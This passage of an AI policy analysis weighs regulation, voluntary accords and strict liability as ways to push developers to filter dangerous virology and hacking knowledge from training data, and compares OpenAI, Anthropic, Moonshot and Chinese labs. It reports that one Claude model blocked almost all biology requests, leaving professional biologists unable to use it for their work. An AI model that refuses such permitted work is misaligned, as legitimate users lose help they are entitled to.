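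The Act also requires a public summary of training content, but a developer can complete the official form without disclosing whether it filtered any virology. The form has a section on removing illegal content, where OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads is legal, so that section doesn't cover it. The only place to report filtering such papers is an optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI wrote "N/A".

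California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on transparency. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of such risks includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require companies to filter training data, but a company that promised to do so in its framework would have to follow through, which may discourage ambitious promises.

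The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027. The announced steps don't commit any company to filtering its training data. If a company does filter, an auditor with access to the data could check the filter, which would solve part of the secrecy problem.

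All three therefore call for risk management, but none requires removing knowledge. This is reasonable while experts still disagree about which safeguard protects best, because a law that required filtering could force developers to adopt a measure that search tools are making less useful. But the rules also do little to reduce competitive pressure, because a developer that removes knowledge bears the loss alone if its rivals can satisfy the same rule with something less burdensome.

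### Strict liability

Another way to shift the cost is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Under strict liability, a company is responsible even if it wasn't careless and meant no harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

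The argument for strict liability starts from a weakness in ordinary negligence law, which usually requires a victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer whose classifiers are as good as its rivals' could argue that it met that standard, so it has little legal reason to add a filter. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defence, so the developer benefits from any measure that lowers its expected payments by more than the measure costs. Lawmakers could leave developers to decide whether filters, removable modules or classifiers work best, since developers know more about their own models.

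How much this would change depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $20 billion of damage, and a filter would prevent a quarter of such attacks. To a developer that had to pay for all the damage, the filter would be worth

0.001 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $5 million a year

In this invented example, the filter would be worth $1 million a year to the developer if courts could trace only one attack in five to the model, and $5 million if they could trace every attack. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose $10 million in sales if 0.1% of its business left because the model was weaker at biology, so filtering would be unprofitable even with perfectly enforced liability. With damage of $200 billion and perfect tracing, the filter would be worth $50 million and the developer would probably adopt it.

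Kahn lists the objections that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. It might not work because investigators may fail to trace an attack to a model, and because no company can pay more than it owns, a limit that matters most for the worst attacks.

Strict liability is a serious threat to open-weight models because their developers can't control what strangers do with them. A developer that had to pay for harm from every altered copy might stop releasing weights altogether. If it kept releasing them, it would have a strong reason to remove dangerous knowledge, since it can't rely on classifiers or refusals for protection. Strict liability would therefore encourage removal most strongly in open-weight models, where removal is most useful, but fewer of those models might be released.

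The objection about customers is probably about a similar problem of control. A developer that is liable for what its customers build may prefer to build and sell the products itself.

Strict liability could also lead developers to remove too much knowledge. A developer whose model helps a laboratory find a vaccine earns a subscription fee, while most of the benefit goes to patients. If it had to pay the full cost of any misuse, it would have a financial reason to remove virology altogether, even if society gained more from the vaccines than it lost from misuse. Restricted access would reduce this problem, because the developer could still serve vetted laboratories.

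### Which explanation fits the record

The record contradicts the strongest version of the economic prediction, that competition prevents almost all removal. OpenAI and Moonshot both face strong competition, yet OpenAI filtered a closed model and two open-weight models, and Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability. The best-documented removals are in models that people can download, as one would expect from Wei's explanation.

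But the commercial removals seem shallow. OpenAI halved some of its biology data when it could have removed far more, and neither OpenAI nor Moonshot has shown a large loss of dangerous ability. Both explanations fit this, since a developer might choose a narrow filter because a broader one would remove useful biology for little extra safety, or because users would notice the loss and leave.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and accepted that professional biologists couldn't use the model for their work. It would be unlikely to have done this if its main fear had been losing those customers. Anthropic seems to have avoided filtering mainly because it thought classifiers would protect better and be easier to correct, which supports Wei's account. Competition may still have influenced the decision, since a classifier lets Anthropic sell the full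 model to vetted laboratories, while filtering would have weakened the model for everyone.

The Chinese developers provide better evidence for the economic explanation. The most thorough removal came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that depends less on selling its models than Alibaba or DeepSeek does. Removal would be cheap for those companies too, and their open-weight models have few other lasting safeguards, yet neither has publicly adopted it. Commercial pressure could explain the difference, but a research institute also has its own reasons to try and publish new methods. Alternatively, Alibaba and DeepSeek may consider the risk small.

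The record fits Wei's explanation somewhat better for the leading American developers and leaves the question open for the Chinese companies. This judgement depends on a handful of cases, and secrecy could be distorting it in either direction. If Google revealed that it had removed weapons-related virology from every Gemma model, adoption would look much more common. If OpenAI revealed that its GPT-4o filters had removed only a few thousand web pages, the best example of adoption by a leading developer would be very weak evidence.
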